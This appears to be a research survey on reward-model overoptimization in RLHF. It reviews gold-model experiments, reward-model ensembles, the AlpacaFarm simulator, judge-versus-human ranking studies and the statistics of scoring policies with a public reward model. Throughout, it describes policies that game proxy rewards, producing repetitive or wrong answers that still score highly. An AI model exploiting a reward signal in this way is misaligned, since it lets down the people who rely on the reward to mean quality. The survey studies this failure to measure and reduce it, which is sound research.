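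The distinction matters for a common remedy, collecting fresh labels on the current policy's responses and retraining the proxy. If the reinforcement learning formula applies anew in each round and the distances d add up, splitting the optimization into k equal rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × log k. This gain comes entirely from the β term, so new rounds of labelling don't reduce the part of the gap that α captures. Gao and colleagues derived this result but didn't test it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

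*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a related result mathematically. It compares the best policy under the gold reward with the best policy under a proxy, both with a KL penalty. The gap between them depends on the proxy's mean squared error and grows as the penalty weakens. The proof assumes that errors average to zero across possible proxies, so it doesn't cover biases that proxies share, such as scoring long answers too highly.

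### Comparing algorithms at equal KL divergence

In the runs by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score. Policies trained with different penalties lay on the same curve of gold score against KL divergence. A stronger penalty only made the run settle at a lower KL divergence, so a developer could have reached the same gold score by training without a penalty and stopping sooner. The penalty did raise the proxy score at a given KL divergence, so a developer watching only the proxy would have thought it was helping. The team warns that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

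KL divergence is a good gauge of how far optimization has gone within one algorithm, but it is misleading for comparisons between algorithms. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step modifies the result of the last one, and without a penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that growth may be unrelated to reward, since a policy can move many nats away by changing its phrasing in ways that affect neither reward model's score. A small, targeted change can also alter a policy's behaviour a great deal while adding little KL divergence.

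This can reverse a ranking of methods. For example, the best-of-n curve above has α = 1 and β = 0.2, and a hypothetical reinforcement learning curve might have α = 0.6 and β = 0.2. At 6.25 nats, best-of-n has a gold score of 1.25 and reinforcement learning has 1.04, but the reinforcement learning curve keeps rising until about 55 nats, where it reaches 1.48. A paper that compares the two at an equal KL divergence of 6.25 nats will therefore recommend best-of-n, while a paper that compares their peaks will recommend reinforcement learning.

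Comparing peaks shows how good the policy can get, which is what most developers want to know, but it assumes they can find the peak without a gold model. Gao and colleagues suggest the proxy score as another gauge, since both algorithms try to raise it. On a plot of gold score against proxy score, their two methods looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in the proxy score to reach the same gold score, but it peaked higher.

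Even a fair comparison of methods may hold only for the proxy used. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives a toy calculation with a few outputs, in which the starting policy has a true reward of 0.31. One proxy overrates bad outputs that are rare at the start. A flexible method, which can shift probability to any output, raises the true reward to about 0.67, but the true reward then drops to 0.40 as those bad outputs become more likely. A restricted method, which can only move along one fixed family of policies, ends at 0.60. Another proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common. With that proxy, the restricted method's true reward falls to 0.04 while its proxy score reaches 0.87. The example gives a reason to repeat a ranking with several proxies before trusting it.

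### Coste's public version

Nobody outside OpenAI could repeat Gao's experiments with the same gold model. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) rebuilt them from public components. Their gold model was the version of AlpacaFarm's 7B reward model trained on human preferences. The policy was Pythia 1.4B, and the proxy reward models, also based on Pythia, had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model labeled them.

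Gao's gold model always labeled the response it scored higher as the better one, whereas human annotators disagree about a quarter of the time or more. Coste and colleagues therefore ran the experiment both with clean labels and with 25% of the labels flipped at random.

The pattern Gao and colleagues found appeared again with the new models, which suggests it was not specific to GPT-3 or to OpenAI's gold model. But with best-of-n, Coste and colleagues found the decline hard to observe unless they added label noise. Computing limits kept them to 12,500 samples per prompt, a KL divergence of 8.4 nats. Generating and scoring that many for 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours on A100 chips.

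Their main question was whether several proxies together are harder to exploit than one. Such a group is an ensemble. They trained five proxies on the same data, changing only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples, and tried three ways of combining the scores:

- Mean optimization takes the average of the five scores.
- Worst-case optimization takes the lowest.
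- Uncertainty-weighted optimization takes the average and subtracts λ times the variance of the five scores.

Suppose five proxies score one response 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 4.0, and all score a second response 1.4. The first response has the higher average, 1.6 to 1.4, because a single proxy overrates it. The worst-case rule scores it 0.9, and uncertainty weighting with λ = 0.5 scores it about 0.88, so the second response scores higher under both rules.

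With best-of-n and 44M proxies, ensembles improved the final gold score over single proxies by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy ones. Plain averaging overoptimized with noisy labels, but the worst-case and uncertainty-weighted rules did not overoptimize in either case.

A percentage gain in reward is hard to interpret because it depends on where the scale has its zero. Coste and colleagues also report win rates, which avoid this problem. In the noisy best-of-n case, the ensembles' responses had the higher gold score on about 58% of prompts, which is a real advantage but sounds much smaller than a 75% gain in reward. With 1.3B proxies and the same noise, the win rate for uncertainty weighting rose to about 74%.

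With PPO, the two cautious rules (worst-case and uncertainty weighting) reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 removed the rest without a noticeable loss of gold score. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which clearly lowered the policy's final score. This fits Gao's account of the penalty as early stopping, since a strong penalty halts the policy before it has made much progress. A better reward signal lets the policy progress further before quality falls.

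The study also gives reason for caution about choosing proxies by their validation loss. Gao and colleagues had weak evidence that proxies with equal loss hold up equally well under optimization. But among the five proxies Coste and colleagues trained on clean labels, the one with the worst validation loss did not overoptimize, while some with lower losses did. The differences in loss were small, so this result does not show that validation loss is useless, but it could not identify the robust proxy here.

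Their PPO plots also use a different horizontal scale from their best-of-n plots. To reduce statistical noise, the team estimated KL divergence for PPO by averaging half the square of the log-probability ratio instead of the ratio itself. The two estimates agree closely only when the policies are similar. If the log ratio were 4 on every response, averaging the ratio would give 4, while averaging half its square would give 8. So 50 nats in their PPO plots may not measure the same quantity as 50 nats in another paper.

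One test prompt in the sample answers asks for the closest airport to Seattle. A policy trained by PPO against a single proxy names the right airport, then repeats over and over that it is "a major hub". The cautious ensembles' answers are less repetitive, and Coste and colleagues judge them much better. But the five ensemble answers that name Seattle-Tacoma put it 10.7, 17.6, 23.7, 43 and 70 miles away. The ensembles improved the policy's score on the gold model, which evidently did not require getting the distance right.

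### The same design with other gold models

By 2026, the design had become a routine test for new kinds of reward model. A team trains its own proxy and some standard ones, optimizes a policy against each, and reports which policy gets the highest gold score.

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from the fact that annotators often split over a pair of responses. A Bradley–Terry model can express a split only by moving the two scores closer together. Their model gives each response a mean reward r and a standard deviation s, and predicts

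P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and every s leaves all the predictions unchanged, so preference pairs alone cannot determine the values. Fang and colleagues therefore add two rough labels per response, which record whether its quality passes a low and a high threshold. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a response passes the first with probability 0.84 and the second with probability 0.5. Only a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 fit both numbers.

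They tested this with UltraRM-13B as the gold model and Llama-3.2-1B as the policy, using 500 prompts and up to 64 samples per prompt. Their proxies beat the standard ones under best-of-n and stayed stable under PPO, where two of the three standard proxies quickly degraded. Ranking responses by a low quantile of the predicted reward instead of its mean raised gold scores further. This penalizes responses whose predicted reward is uncertain, much as Coste's uncertainty weighting does, but it needs only one network.

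*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) changes how the reward model computes its score. The network gives each response a set of non-negative factor activations, most of them near zero, and the reward is the sum of these activations multiplied by a shared set of non-negative weights. If a factor tracks something superficial, training can push its weight toward zero, which removes its effect on the score of every response. On a test set where the worse responses are deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and score was 0.12, compared with 0.49 for a standard reward model.

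Their gold model was a Mistral-7B reward model trained on Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preference data. They sampled up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from two small Gemma models. On the newer Gemma, the standard proxy gave its chosen responses higher scores than the other two proxies gave theirs, but the gold model scored the standard proxy's choices lowest.

Both 2026 studies omit step 2 of the original design. They train their proxies on existing preference datasets and use the gold model only to score the results. In Gao's and Coste's experiments, a gap between proxy and gold meant that the proxy had failed to learn its target. In the 2026 studies, the gap can also mean that the annotators' preferences differ from what the gold model rewards, so a proxy that learned those preferences perfectly could still score poorly with the gold model.

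| Experiment | Gold model | Policy | Source of proxy labels | Largest n (KL divergence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | OpenAI 6B, unreleased | GPT-3, 1.2B and 6B | Gold model | 60,000 (10 nats) |
| Coste and colleagues | AlpacaFarm 7B | Pythia 1.4B | Gold model, with and without 25% noise | 12,500 (8.4 nats) |
| Duan and colleagues | Mistral-7B, Unified-Feedback | Gemma, two 2B versions | Unified-Feedback | 405 (5.0 nats) |
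| Fang and colleagues | UltraRM-13B | Llama 3.2, 1B | MultiPref annotators | 64 (3.2 nats) |

The scores in these experiments are on different scales, so a gain of 0.8 on UltraRM may be a larger or smaller improvement than a gain of 0.8 on the Mistral model. Many papers shift their curves to start at zero, including *APLOT* (2025), which tests another new kind of reward model with the 27B Skywork model as gold. The shift removes differences in zero point but not in unit size. Dividing by the standard deviation, as Gao and colleagues did, gives a unit that still depends on the gold model, the prompts and the policy.

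Some papers report a different quantity. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the share of prompts on which the gold model prefers the policy's output to a reference response. Its gold model is an 8B Skywork model for some policies and GPT-4.1 Nano, a general language model, for others, so even results within the paper may not be comparable.

Results also depend on how far each team optimized. With clean labels, Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing any decline by 8.4 nats. A best-of-n curve that is still rising at 3.2 nats is therefore weak evidence that a proxy resists overoptimization, although it can show which proxy selects better responses over that range. Determining whether Fang's or Duan's reward model is better would require running both with the same policy, prompts and gold model.

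### What the gold model has to get right

The design is good at isolating causes because the experimenter can change the number of labels, the amount of noise or the size of the proxy while holding the others fixed. It is also a sensible first test for a new method. A method that can't keep a policy improving against a fixed and perfectly consistent target is unlikely to do better with human judges.

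Drawing conclusions about people also requires assuming that the gold model resembles human judgement on the responses the policy produces after optimization. Agreement on ordinary responses is not enough, because optimization moves the policy away from them. After heavy optimization, both reward models may be scoring text unlike anything in their training data. If both overrate long answers, the policy will write longer answers and both curves will rise, even while people like the responses less.

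Shared errors are likely when the two models have a common origin. Gao and colleagues, whose models all came from the GPT-3 family, warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings. Wang and colleagues raise the same concern about shared pretraining. Coste's gold model came from LLaMA and the proxies from Pythia, which reduces this risk. Duan and colleagues also used different families, but their gold model and main proxies were trained on the same preference collection, so both could have picked up its annotators' habits.

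The test prompts can also overlap with the gold model's training data. Fang and colleagues name Unified-Feedback as the source of their prompts in one place and UltraFeedback in another. Their gold model, UltraRM, was trained on UltraFeedback, so if the prompts came from there, its training data may have included some of them.

Flipping a quarter of the labels at random makes the experiment more realistic only by adding random mistakes. These partly cancel out with enough data, but human mistakes are often biased, for instance toward answers that sound confident. Gao and colleagues describe this mismatch between the labels and what people want as a separate source of overoptimization, and say their design does not capture it. Their example is a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball.

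They also did not expect that their models could manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for systems that could. The later experiments described here do little to test this, since the policies scored with a gold model had at most 7 billion parameters.

Duan and colleagues checked one result with people. Two experts with doctorates compared 50 pairs of responses from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after PPO with the new reward model. On average, they preferred the trained policy in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%, with 18% ties. GPT-4.1 judged the same two models on the full benchmark, and the corresponding figures were 50%, 22% and 28%. This is encouraging, but the sample is small and the experts differed in how often they called a tie (6% against 30%). The comparison was also with the model before PPO, so it does not test whether human judgments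 support the gold model's ranking of the new proxy above a standard one.

A more direct test would adapt a measurement from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which checks every 50 training steps how often the proxy and the gold model agree about pairs of responses from the current policy. Replacing the proxy's judgements with human ones would show whether the gold model still agrees with people as the policy changes, and roughly when it stops agreeing.

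## Whether simulated comparisons rank methods as people do

A judge can disagree with people about many individual responses and still rank training methods in the right order. Most researchers care most about the order, since they use these experiments to choose a method. To check the order, researchers have to run the same methods once with people and once without, then compare the two rankings. The main direct test comes from the 2023 work on AlpacaFarm, a simulator from Stanford CRFM.

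AlpacaFarm's judge is a pool of 13 simulated annotators, not a reward model. Five run on GPT-4, four on ChatGPT and four on Davinci003. Their prompts differ in examples and output format, and two of the GPT-4 prompts tell the model to prefer long or short answers.

### Two pipelines for every method

Each method starts from "SFT 10k", which is LLaMA 7B fine-tuned on 10,000 demonstrations. In the simulated pipeline, the pool labels 10,000 pairs of responses, a quarter of the labels are flipped at random, and a model is trained with the method on these labels. The pool then compares that model with Davinci003 on 805 instructions, this time without flipping any labels. In the human pipeline, crowdworkers label the pairs, a separate model is trained on their labels, and crowdworkers make the final comparison. "PPO" in the results therefore refers to two different models, one per pipeline.

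The 805 instructions come from five public test sets. The Stanford team chose the mix to resemble what people had typed into a public demo of its Alpaca model, and checked it against 200 of those requests. Simulated win rates on the two sets matched closely (r² = 0.97). The pool judged both sets, so the match supports the choice of instructions but is not evidence that the pool judges as people do.

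Human labels for the 10,000 training pairs cost a one-off $3,000, and evaluating each model on the 805 instructions cost $242. Simulated labels cost $6 per 1,000 for training and $12 per 1,000 for evaluation, or about $60 and $10 for the same work. Training labels are cheaper because the team replaces half of them with coin tosses, half of which are right by chance, and pays a language model only for the rest.

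The team gave 34 crowdworkers a 25-question test and kept the 16 who agreed with the team's own answers more than 70% of the time. It later removed one worker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time. Random clicking would give the same rate, so this person may just have been careless, but filtering people by their agreement with GPT-4 makes the human results slightly less independent of the simulation.

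### The two rankings

All win rates below are against Davinci003, and most have a standard error of about 1.7 points.

| System | Simulated win rate (%) | Human win rate (%) | Learned from preferences in both pipelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 69.8 | No |
| ChatGPT | 61.4 | 52.9 | No |
| PPO | 46.8 | 55.1 | Yes |
| Best-of-1024 | 45.0 | 50.7 | Yes |
| Expert iteration | 41.9 | 45.7 | Yes |
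| SFT 52k | 39.2 | 40.7 | No |
| SFT 10k | 36.7 | 44.3 | No |
| Binary FeedME | 36.6 | 37.9 | Yes |
| Davinci001 | 24.4 | 32.5 | No |
| LLaMA 7B | 11.3 | 6.5 | No |

SFT 52k is the same base model fine-tuned on more demonstrations, and binary FeedME fine-tunes SFT 10k on the preferred response in each pair.

Stanford CRFM reports a Spearman correlation of 0.98 between the two rankings, where 1 means the rank orders match exactly. The paper mentions eleven systems but gives both win rates for only ten, and the correlation across those ten is also 0.98. Without the four systems the team did not train (GPT-4, ChatGPT, Davinci001 and the original LLaMA), the correlation is 0.94 and R² is 0.83.

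Two neighbouring pairs swap places between the human and simulated rankings. People preferred SFT 10k to SFT 52k by 3.6 points, while the pool preferred SFT 52k by 2.5. Both gaps are small enough to be chance. The other swap is harder to dismiss because, although people's 2.2-point preference for PPO over ChatGPT could also be chance, the pool preferred ChatGPT by 14.6 points. The team does not consider this a major mistake, since nobody would expect a 7B model to be much better than ChatGPT. Answer length does not explain the disagreement. The team told ChatGPT to keep its answers short, and people tend to favour long ones, but the pool favours them about as strongly. The team also found that simulated annotators prefer text from the model they run on, which may better explain the disagreement because ChatGPT powers four of the 13 annotators in the pool.

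A rank correlation counts this disagreement as one swap, however large the gap. Easy cases also raise the correlation a lot. Any competent judge would rank GPT-4 first on this list and the original LLaMA, which has had no instruction training, last.

The evidence about methods is much weaker than the 0.98 suggests. Of the six systems behind the 0.94, the two SFT models use no preference data, so each is the same model in both pipelines. The other four, PPO, best-of-1024, expert iteration and binary FeedME, each learned once from simulated preferences and once from human preferences. They rank in the same order both times, which would happen by chance one time in 24. The order of the top two is also not very certain, since PPO leads best-of-1024 by only 1.8 points in simulation and 4.4 with people.

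The simulation also missed one case where training made the model worse. It scored binary FeedME level with its starting model, SFT 10k, while people rated binary FeedME 6.4 points lower.

Some of the most useful comparisons are missing. DPO tied with PPO in simulation at 46.8%, but the team reports no human result for DPO. The team also skipped human evaluation for Quark, which fine-tunes on the highest-scoring samples, and for binary reward conditioning, which tags responses as good or bad before fine-tuning, because both had done badly in development. The experiment therefore could not have shown whether people would have liked a method that the simulation rejected.

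A ranking of methods can also transfer from simulation to human feedback when the methods' hyperparameters do not. AlpacaFarm used a KL penalty weight of 0.002 for PPO in simulation and 0.02 with human preferences, partly because the two reward models' scores were on different scales. Anyone who develops a method in AlpacaFarm still has to tune it again on human data.

### People did not prefer the simulated models

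People also judged policies trained only on simulated labels. PPO trained on the pool's noisy labels had a human win rate of 43%, compared with 44% for SFT 10k, the model it started from. The win rate was 50% when PPO was trained on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt and 55% when it was trained on human labels.

In simulation, PPO had raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8%. People saw no improvement at all.

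This is compatible with the matching rankings because each pipeline uses its own judge for both the training labels and the final scores. A method does well if it is good at learning whatever the labels reward, and that ability seems to carry over from one judge to another. What a particular policy has learned from the pool carries over much less. AlpacaFarm therefore supports using a simulation to choose a method for training on human preferences, but not assuming that people will like a policy with a high simulated score.

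### Why noisier judges gave better rankings

The pool agreed with the majority vote of three crowdworkers on 65% of pairs, about as often as another crowdworker did (66%). A single GPT-4 prompt agreed on 68%, which is a reason to use the best single prompt instead of the pool.

Stanford CRFM trained PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration on labels from a single GPT-4 prompt, run deterministically. This annotator agreed with people better than the pool's noisy training labels did. But win rates kept rising with further optimization, whereas with human labels they rose and then fell. The single-prompt simulation also made best-of-1024 look much better than PPO, although people preferred PPO. A developer relying on it would have chosen the wrong method and optimized it for too long.

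The team's explanation is that variation in human labels makes the reward model worse and easier to exploit. The team measured this variation as how often one annotation differs from the majority of three others. The rate was 0.35 for people, 0.43 for the pool with flipped labels, 0.26 for the pool without them and 0.10 for the single GPT-4 prompt.

A further best-of-n experiment separated the effect of using 13 annotators from the effect of flipping labels. Without flips, neither the pool of annotators nor the single prompt produced a decline. Adding flips to the single prompt produced most of the effect, so the noise matters more than having 13 annotators. The team tried flipping 0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35% of labels, and chose 25% because it was the lowest rate that produced overoptimization. The simulator therefore resembles people on this point partly because the team tuned it, though the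 ranking of methods is a separate result.

Flipped labels greatly increase the number of labels needed to compare close pairs. If people prefer one response 60% of the time, flipping a quarter of the labels lowers the recorded rate to 55%. This halves the margin over an even split, so estimating it with the same relative precision takes about four times as many labels. For close pairs like this one, 10,000 noisy labels are about as informative as 2,500 clean ones.

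Gao and colleagues found overoptimization with noise-free labels from a gold model, so it doesn't require noise. The two results fit together if noise makes the decline start sooner. Best-of-1024 corresponds to a KL divergence of only 5.9 nats, and Coste and colleagues had trouble seeing a decline with clean labels even at 8.4. The size of the proxy may matter too. The Stanford team's proxies had 7 billion parameters, more than any in the two gold-model studies, and larger proxies are less prone to overoptimization. But the Stanford proxies were trained on far fewer labels, which should have made them worse.

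Win rate may also miss a decline, because it changes only when a response stops beating the fixed baseline, while a gold score falls whenever responses get worse. A policy could go from clearly better than Davinci003 to slightly better and keep the same win rate. The 5.9-nat limit applies only to best-of-n, so either this insensitivity or the size of the proxy would have to explain why PPO showed no decline with the single prompt. Running the same proxy over the same range with both kinds of labels, and recording both gold scores and win rates, would separate these explanations.

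### What carries over to reward models

The gold-model experiments have the same structure as AlpacaFarm's simulated pipeline, in which the same judge labels the training pairs and scores the results. AlpacaFarm is some evidence that rankings produced this way match people's rankings. But a frozen reward model always prefers the same response from a given pair. In this respect it resembles the single GPT-4 prompt, which ranked PPO and best-of-1024 incorrectly. Adding label noise, as Coste and colleagues did, is a sensible precaution. A single reward model also lacks the mixture of prompts and base models in AlpacaFarm's pool, so nothing averages out its particular errors.

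AlpacaFarm offers less support for the other common design, in which a researcher scores finished policies with one reference reward model, regardless of their training data. In its closest test of this design, people judged the simulated PPO model. The pool had preferred that model to SFT 10k by a wide margin, but people did not.

AlpacaFarm also assumes a judge much more capable than the models it compares, which limits how strong those models can be. GPT-4 was far ahead of a 7B LLaMA in 2023, but teams training the strongest models have no such judge. The AlpacaFarm team validated the simulator only on fairly simple, single-turn instructions and one base model.

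### Later checks against human rankings

In *JuStRank*, Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) tested reward models as judges of whole systems. They used 48 judges, eight of them public reward models, to score 63 language models' responses to 500 difficult prompts. They then compared each judge's ranking of the models with the human ranking from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous responses.

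The table reports agreement as Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way minus the share they order differently. For each reward model, it gives the best result from several ways of combining the model's scores.

| Reward model | Kendall's τ with human ranking | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 0.82 | 91% |
| ArmoRM | 0.80 | 90% |
| Skywork-Reward 8B v0.2 | 0.79 | 89% |
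| OffsetBias 8B | 0.77 | 88% |
| InternLM2 7B and 20B | 0.73 | 87% |
| GRM 3B | 0.72 | 86% |
| Eurus 7B | 0.64 | 82% |

The best LLM judge, a 72B Qwen model, reached 0.83. Small reward models can therefore rank systems about as well as much larger language models while using much less compute.

These are good results for a reference reward model, but the task is easier than comparing RLHF methods. The 63 systems come from many developers and range from weak to strong, whereas methods applied to one starting policy often differ by a few points. The human votes were also on different prompts, and Gera and colleagues assume that the prompts are similar enough.

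Their data also show two kinds of error that an overall correlation can hide. First, many judges exaggerate differences between systems. A system that people prefer 80% of the time wins more than 90% of the time with some judges, so a large gap in a judge's win rates is weaker evidence of a large gap with people. Second, judges tend to misrank the same systems. Most overrated a model called Athene-70B, often ranking it first, and they gave one version of GPT-4 a median rank of 38 when people had placed it 27th. If a new training method produces text in a style that one judge overrates, a second judge may overrate it too.

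Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, removed the difference in prompts by having five LLM judges re-judge 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons among nine systems, so that people and judges saw the same responses. They preregistered a prediction that the median τ would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite each had a τ of 0.89, reversing 2 of the 36 pairs of systems. Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 each had a τ of 0.67, and GPT-6 Luna had only 0.17, with 15 pairs reversed.

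More capable judges did not do better here, since Haiku is smaller and cheaper than Opus. Han and Kim point out that Haiku's preferences are closer to those of Arena voters, which doesn't make its verdicts more correct. Nine systems is a small sample, and the researchers dropped a sixth judge after seeing some of the results, for what they say were logistical reasons.

Collecting more judgments helped only when the judge already tended to prefer the same system as people. On 23 pairs of systems where people had a clear preference, Haiku usually picked the system people preferred after 25 comparisons. Opus failed to pick it reliably on 8 of those pairs, even with the largest samples of up to 100 comparisons. Similarly, scoring thousands of responses won't remove a reward model's bias.

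Adding a judge from a second company did little to prevent errors either. Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with people on 22 of 23 pairs, and both made the same mistake on the remaining pair. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors but gave a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a researcher could not tell whether the second judge was catching the first one's errors or repeating them.

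Agreement also depends on the task. *EIBench* (2026), which tests how well models handle people's emotions, uses two language models as simulators. Their rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.82 and 0.70 with a human ranking, and most of the disagreement came from a few models. For example, annotators disliked seeing Kimi-K2.6's private thoughts in a reply, and the simulators appear to have given this less weight. On marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that LLM judges' rankings typically correlated with those of human panels at 0.35 or less, and it advises against using such judges to rank models.

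*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both LLM judges and people to make the most basic comparison in RLHF, between a policy before and after training. The majority of four LLM judges favoured the trained policy on 63.3% of prompts and the original on 13.3%, while the human majority favoured the trained policy on 50.7% and the original on 8.7%. People called many more ties, but with ties excluded, the trained policy won about 83% of the time with the LLM judges and 85% with people. The human panel was small and non-expert, so this mainly shows that people and the LLM judges agreed on the direction of the improvement.

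Developers more often check reward models against people on single pairs of responses. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that its 8B Llama model agreed with people on 81.2% of pairs in an internal test set, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o. Its developers used automatic benchmarks to compare the policies they trained with their reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) treats agreement on a fixed set of pairs and agreement on a changing policy's responses as separate measurements.

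None of these later studies retrains each method on human labels, as AlpacaFarm did. Doing so for a reward-model yardstick would not be very expensive. At the Stanford team's 2023 prices, human labels for 10,000 training pairs and a human evaluation of four methods would cost just under $4,000.

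## Scoring trained models with a public reward model

The more common use of a public reward model is simpler than the gold-model experiments. Researchers have trained models answer the same prompts, score every response with the published reward model and compare the results. They need no new labels and train no proxy, so they can include any model whose outputs they can collect. They must still choose how to turn thousands of scores into a ranking, and several of these choices can change which method comes first. A researcher who tries every option and reports the most flattering result also introduces a selection effect.

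### Why the prompts have to match

A Bradley–Terry reward model learns only from comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Write r(x, A) for the score of response A to prompt x, and add to every score a number c(x) that depends on the prompt alone. The difference between two responses stays the same:

(r(x, A) + c(x)) − (r(x, B) + c(x)) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

Every predicted preference therefore stays the same, and so does the training loss. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, proves this. The preference data does not determine c(x), so a trained network can end up with a different offset for each prompt.

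Average scores vary a lot between sets of prompts. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a Skywork reward model to score Llama 3 8B Instruct before applying any method to it. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues of the gold-reward experiment.) Llama averaged −0.24 on prompts from HH-RLHF and 1.62 on prompts from SHP, a collection built from Reddit posts. These averages can't show whether Llama answers Reddit questions better or the reward model just gives higher scores to answers to those questions.

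These offsets cancel when two methods answer the same prompts, but they can determine which method scores higher when the prompts differ. Suppose method A deserves a score of 1 on every prompt and method B a score of 0, and the reward model adds 6 to every response about cooking and subtracts 2 from every response about tax. If A answers 30 cooking questions and 70 tax questions, it averages 1.4. If B answers 70 cooking questions and 30 tax questions, it averages 3.6, although its answers are worse on both subjects.

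A comparison that starts with matching prompts can end up with mismatched ones by accident. If a researcher discards one method's unfinished or empty responses, that method has no score on those prompts, and the offsets for those prompts no longer cancel. The researcher has to either drop the same prompts for every method or give failed responses a fixed penalty and report it.

### Mean reward and win rate

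Suppose two methods answer the same three prompts and receive these scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Mean reward | Prompts won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 3.33 | 1 of 3 |
| Method B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 2 of 3 |

A has a much higher mean reward, but B has a win rate of 67%. Both figures are correct. The mean depends on the size of each gap, so one lead of 9 points outweighs two deficits of 1 point. The win rate depends only on which response scored higher.

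A win rate is also an average reward. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) defines the reward as 1 if the first response is preferred to the second and 0 otherwise, and the second response may come from a fixed baseline model. No single prompt can dominate the result because the reward has only these two values.

The Bradley–Terry formula offers a compromise by converting each gap into the probability that a person would prefer A's response. That probability is almost 100% for the gap of 9 and about 27% for each gap of 1 in B's favour. Averaging the three probabilities gives A an expected win rate of 51%, close to a tie. The ordinary win rate exaggerates B's advantage because it counts each one-point lead as a certain win, while the mean exaggerates A's because the probability barely rises between a gap of 5 and a gap of 9.

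Transforming the scores can also reverse the order of the means. If we pass all six scores through the logistic function, A averages 0.67 and B averages 0.73. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that a reward model can pick the better of two responses as long as its scores are an order-preserving transformation of the true reward. Win rates and best-of-n sampling on a single prompt need only the correct order. Mean reward also needs the distances between scores to be right, and a reward model can get these wrong even if it always picks the better response.

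Win rates against a fixed baseline depend on how strong the baseline is. If the baseline scores 0.5 on every prompt, A wins 33% of the time and B wins 100%. If it scores 5 instead, A still wins 33%, but B never wins. A baseline much weaker or stronger than the methods is therefore a poor choice.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (Lee, Cho and Park, 2026) gives a case in which the ranking depends on the summary statistic. It compares five ways of making a model follow stated priorities, such as "80% harmless, 20% helpful". In its summarization test, the priorities weigh a summary's quality against its faithfulness to the post. A method called Panacea has the highest weighted reward when averaged over all the priorities tried (0.670), but the lowest when each method is scored at the priorities it serves worst (−0.618). Panacea also comes last on hypervolume, which measures how much of the range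 of possible trade-offs a method's results cover. All three rankings use the same scorers and test data.

When the mean and the win rate disagree, the responses with the largest score gaps are worth reading. Method A's score of 10 might reflect an excellent answer or text that the reward model badly overrates. Optimization tends to produce overrated text, so a mean that depends on a few very high scores is suspect.

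### Raw and standardized scores

Standardizing all the scores together, by subtracting one constant and dividing by a positive one, makes them easier to read but does not change the order of the methods. Standardizing separately for each prompt can change the order.

The spread of reward model scores can differ from prompt to prompt. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, then compared each response's score with its rank among the 100. For most prompts the two did not match, and the size of the mismatch varied. The same gap in score can therefore separate responses with neighbouring ranks on one prompt and the best response from an average one on another.

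Suppose the standard deviation of the scores is 8 on one prompt and 1 on two others. Method A leads by 4 points on the first prompt and trails by 1 on each of the other two, so its average lead is 0.67 points. If we divide each gap by that prompt's standard deviation, the lead becomes 0.5 and the two deficits stay at 1, so A trails by 0.5 on average.

Standardizing by prompt can exaggerate small differences. If all the responses to a prompt are about equally good, their scores may have a standard deviation of only 0.05. Dividing by it turns a gap of 0.05 into a gap of 1, although the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people would prefer the higher-scoring response only 51% of the time. To train coding agents, *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) standardizes Bradley–Terry scores within each task because they have no common scale across tasks. It then shrinks small deviations from the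 average toward zero to avoid exaggerating them.

Replacing each score with its rank avoids the problem of scale. If a response outscores 80 of 100 responses from a reference model, it has an 80% chance of outscoring one of them chosen at random. Averaging these ranks over prompts gives a win rate against the reference model, based on 100 baseline responses per prompt instead of one. The larger sample makes the win rate depend less on chance, but requires generating many more responses.

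Averaging the scores of two reward models requires rescaling them first. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 1 on reward model X and 10 on reward model Y. Method A leads by 1 point on X, a full standard deviation, and trails by 2 points on Y, a fifth of one. The plain average puts A behind by 0.5, because Y's larger scale gives it more weight. Dividing by the standard deviations first puts A ahead by 0.4. The prompt offsets cancel in both calculations, so they don't cause the reversal.

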